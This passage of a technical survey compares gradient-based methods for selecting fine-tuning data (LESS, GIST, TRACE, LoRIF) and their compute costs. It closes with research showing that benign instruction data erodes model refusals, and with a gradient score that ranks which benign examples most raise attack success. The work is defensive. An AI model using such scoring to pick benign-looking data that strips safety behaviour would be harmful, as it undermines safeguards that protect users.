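The way a developer groups target examples into subtasks can change which data LESS selects. Suppose the target set has a refusal with gradient (1, 0.2) and a helpful answer with gradient (−1, 0.2). If they form one subtask, their mean gradient is (0, 0.2), and a candidate identical to the refusal has a cosine of only 0.20 with it. A candidate with gradient (0, 1) has a cosine of 1, although it may only teach something both responses share, such as a polite tone. If each example is its own subtask, the copy of the refusal scores higher. Safety developers should therefore put refusals and helpful answers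 in separate subtasks.

LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity because dot products favour short responses. It averages an example's loss over the response's tokens, so the example's gradient is the average of its token gradients. The token gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, more so in longer responses. Across the pool, examples with longer responses had smaller gradient norms.

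If a target has gradient (1, 0), a short response with gradient (4, 3) and a long one with gradient (0.9, 0.1) have dot products with it of 4 and 0.9, so ranking by dot product selects the short response. Their cosine similarities are 0.80 and 0.99, so ranking by cosine similarity selects the long response, which is the right choice if the aim is to find the candidate whose direction best matches the target's.

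Xia and colleagues ran the selection both ways on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; TydiQA, which asks questions about passages in nine languages; and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Random: mean length | Random: score | Dot product: mean length | Dot product: score | Cosine: mean length | Cosine: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 105 | 46.5 | 11 | 47.3 | 15 | 50.2 |
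| TydiQA | 105 | 52.7 | 20 | 52.3 | 44 | 56.2 |
| BBH | 105 | 38.9 | 19 | 37.4 | 101 | 41.5 |

Selecting by dot product picked very short examples, which did worse than random data on two of the three benchmarks. In safety data, the same bias would favour one-line refusals over careful answers that explain what the model can and cannot help with.

Normalising the gradients reduces the bias toward short examples but may not remove it. The examples selected for MMLU were still short under cosine similarity, which is reasonable for an exam whose answers are single letters. But Nayak and colleagues later found that LESS chose shorter examples than methods based on embeddings or hidden states did on all five of their tasks, including mathematics and coding. LESS also averages the target gradients within each subtask before normalising them, so target examples with short responses tend to count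 for more in the mean.

### Results on Llama 2

The main results date from 2024, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested. But many later methods use gradients because of these results. The scores for Llama 2 7B were as follows.

| Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | Hidden states 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 45.0 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
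| TydiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

LESS beat random selection by 2.6 to 3.7 points, with standard deviations of at most 0.7 over three runs. Its average was within half a point of training on the whole pool, which has twenty times as much data. The hidden-state method used the same scoring formula but replaced gradients with the final layer's activations at the last token, and it did worse than random selection on every benchmark. BM25, a search method that matches words, beat random selection by about a point at most.

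A few dozen target examples are enough for LESS to select useful data, but too few to train on directly. When Xia and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on them for 100 steps and kept the best checkpoint, it scored 47.3, 52.8 and 36.5 on the three benchmarks, well below its scores with LESS.

On stronger models, the advantage was less clear. For Llama 2 13B, LESS beat random selection by 0.6 points on MMLU, 1.6 on TydiQA and 3.6 on BBH. But comparing LESS only with random selection would miss that fine-tuning on the LESS subset lowered the model's MMLU score from 55.3 to 54.0. It also lowered Mistral 7B's MMLU score, from 62.4 to 61.8.

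The benchmark closest to safety was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With ten target examples, LESS scored 48.0, compared with 41.0 for random data and 44.0 for the whole pool. This is a single result, and it measures truthfulness, not refusal of harmful requests. Xia and colleagues suggest that a future version could replace the target loss with another differentiable measure, such as an estimate of toxicity or harmfulness, but they did not test this.

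Gradients from one model can also select data for another. With Llama 2 7B as the proxy model, the selected data raised Mistral 7B's TydiQA score to 61.7, slightly above the 60.3 from Mistral's own gradients. Selections by three small Pythia models did not work for Llama 2 7B, giving TydiQA scores between 48.7 and 53.0, compared with 52.7 for random data. The derivation requires the two models to have similar dot products between examples, and there is no simple way to know this in advance.

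### What the selected examples have in common

Xia and colleagues inspected some of the selected examples by hand. One target example from TydiQA had a Bengali passage about the history of Bengal and a question about when the region was partitioned. The word-matching method's top choice was a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, and the hidden-state method's was a hate-speech classification task with a Bengali post. LESS chose an English passage about quantum computers with a question about the year one first worked. This example differs from the target in language and topic, but both ask the model to find a date in a passage.

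A safety developer would hope for this. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock might have a gradient close to that of a refusal to write a phishing email, although the texts have little in common. But the Bengali case is one example the researchers picked to illustrate their method, and others are less flattering. When the target question asked whether a sentence about basketball was plausible, LESS gave its top score to a true-or-false question whose answer says that peanuts are vegetables because they are legumes. That example matches the type of task, but its answer is doubtful, so a high score is no evidence that an example is correct.

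The lowest-scoring examples were harder to interpret. Some had gradients that pointed away from the target's, which predicts that training on them would hurt performance on the target. Xia and colleagues read a number of these and found no obvious pattern. If this holds for safety data, reviewers may be unable to confirm by reading a flagged example that training on it would do harm.

### A controlled comparison of representations

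Nayak and colleagues used the same selection rule, greedy round-robin, for all representations to find out how much of LESS's advantage came from its gradients. They computed gradient features as LESS does, including the four checkpoints and 8,192 dimensions. They averaged hidden states over all tokens, giving later ones more weight, and took embeddings from GTR-T5, a small text encoder. The pool was Tulu V2, an instruction dataset, cut down to about 198,000 examples.

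Nayak and colleagues used five target tasks, with 8 to 81 target examples each: BBH, TydiQA, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), coding (Codex), and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. For each task and representation, they trained Llama 2 7B on examples from each of the ten bands of distance from the target set and checked whether closer bands gave a lower target loss.

Only gradient distance passed this test reliably. On every task, the loss rose steadily with gradient distance. Correlations for hidden-state and embedding distance were weak or inconsistent. The farthest band by hidden-state distance gave the lowest loss on BBH, and the farthest by embedding distance gave the lowest on MMLU-Pro. When Nayak and colleagues split the closest band by gradient distance into ten smaller ones, gradient distance still predicted the order of the losses, so it can distinguish even between sets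 of examples that are all close to the target.

The results for accuracy on the test questions were less consistent. Bands closer by gradient distance tended to give better accuracy on four of the five tasks. But the closest bands chosen with embeddings gave better accuracy than the closest bands chosen with gradients on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target set. The ten smaller bands within the closest band led to similar accuracy, so the finer distinctions that gradients made had little practical value.

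Part of the explanation may be that the loss depends only on the probability of one particular response to each target example. Nayak and colleagues also measured it on the same examples that guided the selection. A model can lower this loss by learning the format or phrasing of those responses. Xia and colleagues had already noted that a lower loss on the target set did not always mean higher accuracy. For safety, a model could learn to assign a high probability to "I can't help with that" after ten known harmful requests without getting any better at recognising new ones. Low loss on a target set of refusals therefore can't replace measuring ASR and over-refusal.

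Nayak and colleagues also compared the representations at budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. Gradients gave the lowest target loss on every task at every budget, while hidden states and embeddings sometimes did worse than random selection. Gradients also gave the best accuracy on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro, but hidden states were best on GSM8K and about level with random selection on Codex. Embeddings and hidden states select longer examples, which may be one reason they are competitive at larger budgets.

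A second theorem in the same paper addresses why random selection catches up as the budget grows. It bounds how much lower the loss can be with the closest possible subset than with a random one. The main term that depends on the budget $B$ shrinks in proportion to $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $d = 8{,}192$, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces this term by only 0.04%. If the features vary in only about ten directions, the reduction is 26%. Nayak and colleagues note that the effective dimension could be much lower than 8,192, but they did not measure it. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, so it is more useful for explaining the general pattern than for predicting results at a particular budget.

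### Newer models and a different pool

Gradient distance remained linked to target loss on four newer models of three to seven billion parameters. Its link to accuracy was weaker on models with very long pretraining, such as SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B without fine-tuning beat every fine-tuned version. Either the model could learn nothing more about this task from the pool, or it had already seen the test material in pretraining.

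Changing the pool affected the ranking of methods more. Nayak and colleagues repeated their experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer dataset that covers more mathematics, code and safety-related behaviour. Gradient distance still tracked the target loss, but hidden states and embeddings often matched or beat gradients in accuracy on BBH, Codex and GSM8K. Gradients did consistently better only on TydiQA. On a new pool, gradients will therefore probably give the lowest target loss, but they may not give the best model.

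Two other methods from 2026 give further evidence on newer models. In *GIST*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that Adam's correction is a poor fit for LoRA. Adam rescales each parameter separately, as if each affected the loss independently, but the effects of LoRA's parameters depend on one another because only the product $BA$ affects the output. For example, doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves the model unchanged.

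GIST drops the Adam correction and replaces the random projection with one based on the target set. It uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the target gradients vary most. For MMLU's 285 target examples, 150 directions account for 95% of the variation. GIST projects all gradients onto these directions and compares them by cosine similarity. The compressed vectors have far fewer dimensions than those of LESS, but each new target set requires projecting the whole pool's gradients again.

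Min and colleagues used the same pool and benchmarks as the original LESS experiments and again selected 5% of the data. The table gives the average change in score compared with the untrained model.

| Selection method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +2.6 | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| Hidden states | +1.9 | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| Length of the example | +3.7 | +2.3 | −0.4 |
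| LESS | +5.9 | +3.3 | +1.1 |
| GIST | +6.2 | +4.5 | +1.5 |

Both gradient methods beat the alternatives on average for all three models. The gap between the two gradient methods is small for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and could easily be noise. The Llama 2 7B figures for LESS and random selection are identical to those in the original paper, so they are not an independent replication.

The results for length show that a single benchmark can be misleading. On MMLU, ranking examples by their number of tokens gave higher scores than LESS on all three models, although the difference for Llama 2 7B was within the noise. Ranking by length requires no gradients, no target set and almost no computation. On TydiQA, however, it scored 3 to 5 points lower than LESS.

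Min and colleagues also found that one checkpoint could be better than four. On Llama 3.2 3B, GIST averaged 57.8 with the checkpoint from the first epoch and 56.8 with all four. Xia and colleagues had found the opposite for LESS. Min and colleagues attribute their result to later gradients varying in fewer directions. The two methods process gradients differently, so the finding may not carry over to LESS, but it is a reason to test whether LESS needs four checkpoints.

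*TRACE*, by He, Li and colleagues, reports less favourable results for LESS, using the same pool and benchmarks with larger models. On Llama 3.1 8B, LESS averaged 65.1, random selection 65.2 and the untrained model 66.0. On Qwen2.5 7B, LESS beat random selection by only 0.2 points. On OLMo 7B, an older and much weaker model, it led by 4.7 points. He and colleagues took the LESS figures for Llama and OLMo from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of these results. Even so, LESS's clear advantage on Llama 2 7B did not reappear on the two stronger models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

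TRACE combines gradients with hidden states. After a short warmup, it takes one training step on the whole target set and records how this step changes the model's activations on each example. It then selects candidates whose activations change in the same direction as those of the target examples. Only the target set needs a backward pass. TRACE averaged 68.4 on Llama 3.1 8B, 70.7 on Qwen2.5 7B and 35.1 on OLMo 7B, higher than LESS on all three.

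The Llama figure comes from the best of five layers that He and colleagues tried. The other four gave between 67.0 and 67.5, still above LESS. The gradient step's contribution is less clear. Leaving it out lowered the average by 2.6 points at the best layer but raised it by 0.2 at another, so some of the improvement may come from the activations themselves.

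## What gradient features cost to compute and store

Gradient features take far more compute than embeddings or hidden states. In LESS, most of the compute goes to forward and backward passes on every candidate at each checkpoint, and a smaller share goes to warmup, projection, storage and search.

### Forward and backward passes

Hidden states and embeddings require only a forward pass, which computes each layer's activations in turn from the input text. A gradient also requires a backward pass, which starts from the loss and works back through the layers.

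Jiao and colleagues use a common estimate that, for a model with $N$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token and a backward pass about $4N$. For a seven-billion-parameter model and a 500-token example, computing the hidden states takes about 7 trillion operations, and computing the full gradient, which requires both passes, takes about 21 trillion.

The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass because it does two calculations at every layer. It works out how the loss depends on the layer's input, which it needs to continue to the layer below, and how the loss depends on the layer's weights, which is the gradient. With LoRA, the weight calculation only covers the thin added matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a LoRA rank of 128, the backward pass takes only about an eighth more operations than a forward pass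 through the original matrix. A LoRA gradient therefore takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and a full gradient about as much as three.

Operation counts understate the difference in practice. A backward pass reuses the activations from the forward pass, so the GPU must keep them in memory and can process fewer examples at once. Gradient features also require a separate gradient for each example, whereas ordinary training needs only the sum over a minibatch.

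Even so, model size can affect compute more than the backward pass does. By the same estimate, computing a full gradient with a 0.6-billion-parameter model takes 3.6 billion operations per token, while a forward pass alone through an eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 billion. A developer who uses an eight-billion-parameter model to judge the safety of each example may therefore use more compute than one who computes gradients with a small model. Nayak and colleagues point out that text encoders tend to be much smaller than language models, so embeddings usually need the least compute.

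### The cost of LESS

Xia and colleagues measured the cost of LESS on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, for their pool of about 270,000 examples.

| Step | Grows in proportion to | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup training | Warmup examples × epochs | Second most costly step |
| Computing gradient features | Pool size × checkpoints × dimensions | 48 hours |
| Storing the features | Pool size × checkpoints × dimensions | 17.7 GB |
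| Selecting the data | Pool size × target examples × dimensions | Under 1 minute |

Warmup training takes less compute than computing the features because it uses only 5% of the pool. Four epochs on about 13,500 examples require 54,000 forward and backward passes. Computing features for the whole pool at four checkpoints requires 1.08 million, twenty times as many.

The storage figure follows from the dimensions. Each candidate has 8,192 numbers at each of four checkpoints, and at two bytes per number this comes to

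$$270{,}000 \times 8{,}192 \times 4 \times 2 \approx 17.7 \text{ billion bytes.}$$

Without projection, each vector would have 135 million numbers and the table would take up about 292 TB. Projecting to 1,024 dimensions instead of 8,192 would shrink the table to 2.2 GB.

The projection matrix has 135 million rows and 8,192 columns, or about 1.1 trillion entries, so storing it would take 138 GB even at one bit per entry. Xia and colleagues avoid storing it by using software that generates and applies the matrix as needed. Jiao and colleagues left projection out of their data-selection experiments because it added computation without improving performance. A developer whose target set is fixed in advance can skip projection by scoring each candidate as soon as its gradient is ready and then discarding the gradient, but a new target set would require computing every gradient again.

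The number of checkpoints affects running time more. Using one checkpoint instead of four would cut the feature computation to about 12 hours and the table to 4.4 GB. On Llama 2 7B, though, this lost nearly half of LESS's advantage over random selection.

Selecting data by comparing short vectors takes under a minute, but some selection rules require more computation. Solving an optimal transport problem exactly can take time that grows with the cube of the number of points. Nayak and colleagues add a term to the problem so that an iterative method can solve it faster, and their nearest-neighbour rules consider only the 5,000 candidates closest to each target example.

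### Compressing a gradient from both sides

LESS computes a long gradient and then shortens it, whereas LoGRA, a more recent compression method, never forms the long gradient. Reddy and colleagues used LoGRA's projection in SimpleLoRIF, the method they used to score the Tulu 3 dataset in October 2026.

LoGRA relies on the structure of a gradient within one layer. Let $x_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$, and let $\delta_t$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. The gradient of the layer's weight matrix is a sum of outer products, tables in which each entry of one vector multiplies each entry of the other:

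$$G = \sum_t \delta_t x_t^{\top}$$

LoGRA shortens $x_t$ and $\delta_t$ with two small random matrices, $P_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{out}}$, before multiplying them together:

$$M = \sum_t \left(P_{\mathrm{out}}^{\top} \delta_t\right)\left(P_{\mathrm{in}}^{\top} x_t\right)^{\top}$$

This gives the same result as forming $G$ and projecting its rows and columns afterwards. Suppose one token has $\delta = (3, 1)$ and $x = (1, 2)$, so that $G$ has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). If the signs for $\delta$ are (+, +) and those for $x$ are (+, −), the shortened values are 4 and −1, and their product is −4. Applying both sets of signs to the entries of $G$ also gives 3 − 6 + 1 − 2 = −4.

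For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $G$ has about 16.8 million entries. Reddy and colleagues reduce each dimension to 32, so $M$ has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries. The two random matrices have 262,144 entries in total, whereas a single matrix projecting all of $G$ to 1,024 numbers would need about 17 billion. Like the projection in LESS, the two-sided projection preserves dot products on average.

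### Storing two short vectors for each layer

LoRIF, which builds on LoGRA, compresses $M$ further. The gradient from a single token is exactly one outer product, so it can be reconstructed from two vectors. The gradient from a longer response is a sum of many outer products, but a few directions usually account for most of it. LoRIF can therefore approximate $M$ by a single outer product, $uv^{\top}$. With 32 numbers in each vector, it stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

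The similarity between two examples $z$ and $z'$ is then

$$s(z, z') = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell)$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers. This equals the dot product of the two approximate gradients, without the need to rebuild either of them. For example, $u = (3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 2)$ represent the matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), while $u' = (1, 1)$ and $v' = (2, 0)$ represent the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (2, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding them gives 6 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 8. The formula gives (3 + 1) × 2 = 8.

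Reversing the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves the gradient $uv^{\top}$ unchanged, and the formula above gives the same answer either way. Joining $u$ and $v$ into one long vector and taking an ordinary dot product would not work, because the same gradient could then have two opposite long vectors.

The saving matters for a pool the size of Tulu 3. Llama and Qwen models have seven weight matrices in each transformer block, the repeated unit from which they are built, so features from four blocks have 28 × 64 = 1,792 numbers per example. At two bytes per number, the features for all 939,343 examples take 3.4 GB. Storing $M$ in full would take about 54 GB, and features in LESS's format about 62 GB. All three would fit on a modern disk, but the smallest also fits easily in a single GPU's memory.

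The short vectors also make a large target set practical. Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe responses as their target set, grouped them into clusters, and scored each candidate against the centre of each cluster. They computed each score by averaging the candidate's similarity to the cluster's members, which equals its similarity to the centre. Averaging the $u$ vectors and the $v$ vectors separately would give the wrong centre, because the average of several outer products is generally not an outer product. Comparing every candidate with every target example requires about 41 billion comparisons, but with 1,792 numbers per example, this takes only about as much arithmetic as running a seven-billion-parameter model over twenty examples of 500 tokens each.

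### Dropping the curvature term

LoRIF is an influence-function method, so its score includes an inverse Hessian. It approximates the Hessian using the matrix's strongest directions, which splits the score into a plain gradient dot product and a correction for curvature. SimpleLoRIF keeps only the dot product. Reddy and colleagues argue that they only need to rank examples, which doesn't require calibrated estimates of how the loss would change.

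This argument is incomplete because the correction can also change the ranking. In the earlier two-parameter example, the inverse Hessian turned a helpful example into a harmful one. The tests of cost and quality start from a version without the correction, so they don't measure what is lost by removing it. The finished filter provides better support because it made the fine-tuned models harder to jailbreak.

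### Backpropagating through four blocks

After this simplification, the backward pass used the most compute of the remaining steps. It starts at the network's output, so a developer who only needs gradients from the last few blocks can stop it early. The forward pass still has to run through every block. Suppose a network has 28 blocks, a forward pass takes one unit of compute and a full backward pass takes two. A backward pass through only the last four blocks takes about 0.29 units, which reduces the total from 3 units to about 1.29.

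Reddy and colleagues tested this and three other ways of saving compute on a mathematics benchmark. They trained a model, noted which test questions it got right only after training, and tried to predict these from each question's gradient similarity to its nearest training example. Using gradients from the last four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684. Two blocks gave 0.65, and six or eight did little better than four.

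The other three changes were less useful. Changing the number of projected dimensions had little effect on speed or quality. Reading only the beginning of each example saved time, but Reddy and colleagues considered it risky for longer documents. Using a smaller model to compute the gradients lowered quality too much.

An AUC of 0.684 is modest, and it was measured on mathematics. The blocks that best predict newly solved problems may not be the ones that best reveal a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues chose their blocks to limit computation and storage, whereas DataShield looks for the layer most critical to safety.

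They also report that four blocks gave a "91.53% speedup" over their simplified LoRIF with full backpropagation. This could mean 91.53% less time, making the method about twelve times as fast, or 91.53% more speed, making it nearly twice as fast. The smaller figure fits the operation counts better, because removing the entire backward pass would save at most two-thirds of the arithmetic. A twelvefold gain would need large savings elsewhere. Some savings are plausible, because four blocks require less projection and leave memory free for larger batches.

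### GPU time per example

SimpleLoRIF processed all of Tulu 3 in an hour and a minute on eight H100s, which are faster GPUs than A100s.

| | LESS | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | about 270,000 | 939,343 |
| Model that supplies gradients | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 0.6B |
| Checkpoints | 4 | 1 |
| GPU type | A100 | H100 |
| GPU-hours | 48 | 8.1 |
| GPU-seconds per example | 0.64 | 0.031 |

SimpleLoRIF used about one-twentieth as much GPU time per example as LESS, but most of this difference probably comes from the number of gradients and the size of the model. LESS computes four gradients for each example, so it takes 0.16 seconds per gradient, about five times as long as SimpleLoRIF. Its model, Llama 2 7B, is also nearly twelve times the size of SimpleLoRIF's Qwen3 0.6B, so SimpleLoRIF was slower per gradient relative to model size, even on faster GPUs. This comparison is crude, since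 the examples differ in length and small models often leave part of a large GPU idle. But it suggests that a developer could speed up LESS considerably by using a smaller model and one checkpoint.

SimpleLoRIF also avoids the warmup run, because it takes gradients from a model that has not trained on the pool. When Xia and colleagues skipped the warmup, LESS barely beat random selection. The two methods have different purposes, and it is unknown how much a warmup would improve SimpleLoRIF.

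### First-order and second-order methods

Methods that approximate the Hessian usually take longer still. Jiao and colleagues timed several methods at finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 ordinary chat examples. The times below are in hours on an A6000, a workstation GPU.

| Method | Uses the Hessian | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine similarity | No | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
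| LESS, one checkpoint | No | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| DataInf | Approximately | 1 | 10 | not feasible |
| EK-FAC | Approximately | 4 | 12 | not feasible |

EK-FAC treats the layers of the network as independent so it can invert one block of the Hessian at a time. DataInf avoids inverting a large averaged matrix by inverting the part from each example and averaging the results. Both still took eight to ten times as long as cosine similarity on Llama 3.2 1B, and neither scaled to the eight-billion-parameter model in these tests. On average, both were also worse than cosine similarity at finding the unsafe examples.

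LESS took about an hour longer than plain cosine similarity for every model, probably because of the projection and the Adam correction. The extra hour triples the time for Pythia 1B but adds only an eighth to the time for Llama 3.1 8B, where the passes through the model take most of the time.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on this data took about 24 hours on the same type of GPU, so scoring the pool with gradients added at least a third to the compute needed for a single training run.

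### Whether selection repays its compute

A developer could use the compute needed for selecting data to train on more data instead. Comparing LESS with a random subset of equal size doesn't account for this, because random selection takes almost no compute, so LESS uses more in total.

Jiao and colleagues report total compute alongside accuracy. They selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them with LoRA for two epochs. Training makes 20,000 forward and backward passes, which take about as much compute as 40,000 forward passes. Computing hidden states takes a forward pass for each of the 200,000 candidates, or five times the compute of training. Computing gradients at one checkpoint takes a forward and a backward pass for each candidate, or ten times the compute of training.

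| Selection method | Total compute | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three) | 1× | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Word matching (BM25) | 1× | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Hidden states, weighted average | 6× | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 11× | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS, one checkpoint | 11× | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Neither gradient method beat random selection on any of the three benchmarks. The developer could have used LESS's compute to train on 110,000 random examples, more than half of the pool. Using all four checkpoints would have raised the total compute to about 41 times that used for training.

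The difference in running time was somewhat smaller. On one L40S, another data-centre GPU, training took an hour and a half, computing hidden states took nearly four hours, and computing gradients took nearly nine. Selecting data by gradients and then training on it therefore took about seven times as long as training on a random subset.

The original LESS results are more favourable on accuracy but have the same problem with compute. Computing the features takes 1.08 million passes, the same number as training on the entire pool for four epochs. Training on the entire pool also gave Llama 2 7B a slightly higher average score than LESS did. For a developer with a single target task, LESS therefore saved no compute compared with training on the entire pool.

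Selection can take much less compute if the developer approximates influence instead of computing a gradient for every example. Jiao and colleagues also tested selection during pretraining, with a pool of one million web documents and a model of about one billion parameters. MATES, one of the methods they tested, measures the effect of single training steps on some examples and trains a small text model to predict this effect for the rest. It raised the average benchmark score from 46.7 with random data to 47.8, using 13% more compute than training alone. Gradient similarity reached 47.6 at eleven times the compute. A classifier that rates the educational value of a document reached 47.7 with 7% more compute, without using influence. Later in training, the classifier scored highest, at 50.6, compared with 50.3 for gradient similarity, 50.1 for MATES and 49.8 for random data.

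### Reusing features and using smaller models

Reusing the LESS table for many target sets reduces the compute per selection. Divided among ten target sets, the table's 48 hours come to less than five hours each. The 285 target examples for MMLU would take about three minutes at 0.64 GPU-seconds each.

Other people can reuse the features too. Reddy and colleagues released an online tool that lets researchers change how much of Tulu 3 to remove or filter only parts of it. Researchers whose datasets share sources with Tulu 3 can check the shared examples without computing any gradients. But new examples need their own gradients from the same checkpoints, and features from one model may not suit its successor.

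A smaller proxy model reduces the compute needed for gradients, even for a single selection. Nayak and colleagues found that models with 135 million parameters could select data for much larger ones. Such a model has about one-sixtieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. In Jiao and colleagues' set-up, using it to compute the gradients would take less than a fifth as much compute as training, instead of ten times as much.

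Xia and colleagues found that even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters could be used to select useful data for larger Pythia models, although it could not do the tasks itself. Data selected using a smaller proxy model's gradients can also work as well as data selected using the larger model's own. Llama 2 13B scored 54.6 on MMLU and 57.5 on TydiQA with data selected using Llama 2 7B's gradients, compared with 54.0 and 54.6 using its own. On BBH, its own gradients gave a slightly better score, 50.6 compared with 49.9.

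But proxies do not always work. Small Pythia models failed to select useful data for Llama 2 7B, and Reddy and colleagues got worse results with smaller models in their mathematics test. A developer can check a proxy by computing gradients from both models for a few thousand examples and comparing the rankings. This check takes little compute, but a proxy that ranks examples differently might still select useful data.

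### When compute is not the scarce resource

Comparing methods at equal compute makes sense when more data is free, but human labels are expensive. Assuming an A100 costs $2 an hour, computing LESS features for 270,000 examples costs $96. At $1.30 per label, that would pay for about 74 human labels. A developer with a budget of 10,000 labels would recover the cost if better selection made the labels even 1% more useful.

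The comparison also depends on the assumption that training on more data can replace careful selection. This may hold for general ability, since a larger random sample contains more useful examples. It is less likely to hold when the aim is to remove data that weakens refusals, because a larger sample also contains more harmful examples. In that case, the compute needed for gradients has to be weighed against the harm that examples left in the data would do and the resources needed to find them in other ways.

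## Finding benign data that erodes safety by comparing gradients

Fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset can weaken a model's refusals even when the dataset contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this with Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which initially refused almost every harmful request. They fine-tuned the models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions and answers. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. They gave each fine-tuned model 330 harmful requests from eleven categories, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a grade of 5 counted towards the attack success rate (ASR).

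| Training data | Llama 2 7B Chat: before | After | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | – | – |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised ASR much further, to 80.0% for Llama 2 and 91.8% for GPT-3.5. But a moderation filter might catch those examples, while Alpaca contains nothing for it to flag. Adding refusals to the training data only partly restored safety. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5's ASR from 31.8% to 21.8%, and mixing in 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%.

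He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether particular benign examples are responsible for eroding safety. If they are, a developer could rank a dataset by risk before training on it, then inspect or remove the riskiest examples. Their method is a simplified version of LESS, which Xia had also led.

### Scoring candidates against harmful and safe references

He and colleagues built their reference examples from ten requests about illegal activities, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal. The compliant answers came from the harmful examples used by Qi and colleagues. The refusals came from a safety-trained model and included stock apologies and more varied explanations for refusing.

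For each example, the method computes the gradient of the loss on the first ten tokens of the response, using the chat model before fine-tuning. It uses only one checkpoint and no warmup run, because the aim is to predict the effect of a very short training run. The opening of a response usually shows whether the model is refusing or helping, and He and colleagues found that gradients from these tokens were more informative than gradients from the full response. If the loss were averaged over a full 200-token answer, the first ten tokens would make up only a twentieth of it.

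Like LESS, the method then normalises each gradient to length 1 so that short responses do not dominate. Averaging the normalised gradients of the compliant answers gives a harmful mean, $g_{\text{harm}}$, and averaging those of the refusals gives a safe mean, $g_{\text{safe}}$. A candidate $z$ with normalised gradient $g(z)$ gets the score

$$s(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

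By the Taylor estimate behind TracIn, the first term predicts how much training on $z$ would raise the probability of the compliant answers, and the second does the same for the refusals. A candidate scores highly if training on it would raise the probability of compliance more than that of refusal. Scoring each candidate takes only two dot products, however many reference examples there are.

The score can also be written as a single dot product:

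$$s(z) = g(z) \cdot (g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}})$$

Subtracting one mean from the other cancels whatever they share, which is likely to be a lot because the requests are identical and both sets of answers are fluent English about crime. Apart from the normalisation and the restriction to ten tokens, the difference is also the direction of the DPO gradient at the start of training on preference pairs that wrongly mark the compliant answer as better.

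Suppose each gradient has two entries, the first for what the harmful and safe sets share and the second for complying instead of refusing. If the harmful mean is (0.9, 0.3) and the safe mean is (0.9, −0.3), subtracting the safe mean from the harmful mean gives (0, 0.6).

| Candidate's gradient | One-sided score (harmful mean only) | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.54 | −0.36 |
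| (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.54 | 0.36 |

The one-sided score ranks (1, 0) highest, although training on it would not favour compliance over refusal. It ranks (0.8, −0.6) second, although that candidate pushes the model towards refusing, and it ranks (−0.8, 0.6) last, although that candidate pushes the model towards complying. The two-sided score ranks all of these correctly.

This account of why safe references help is an interpretation. He and colleagues suggest only that similarity to harmful examples may miss other factors that raise ASR. The cancellation is also limited, because every consistent difference between the two sets of answers remains after the subtraction, including differences unrelated to safety. If the compliant answers are mostly numbered steps and the refusals are paragraphs, examples with numbered steps will score higher.

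### Results on Alpaca and Dolly

He and colleagues first used keywords to remove harmful material and existing refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. They then selected 100 examples from each dataset and fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 2 7B Chat on each set for 25 steps (five epochs in batches of 20). They tested the fine-tuned models on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and again only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the average ASR and standard deviation over five runs.

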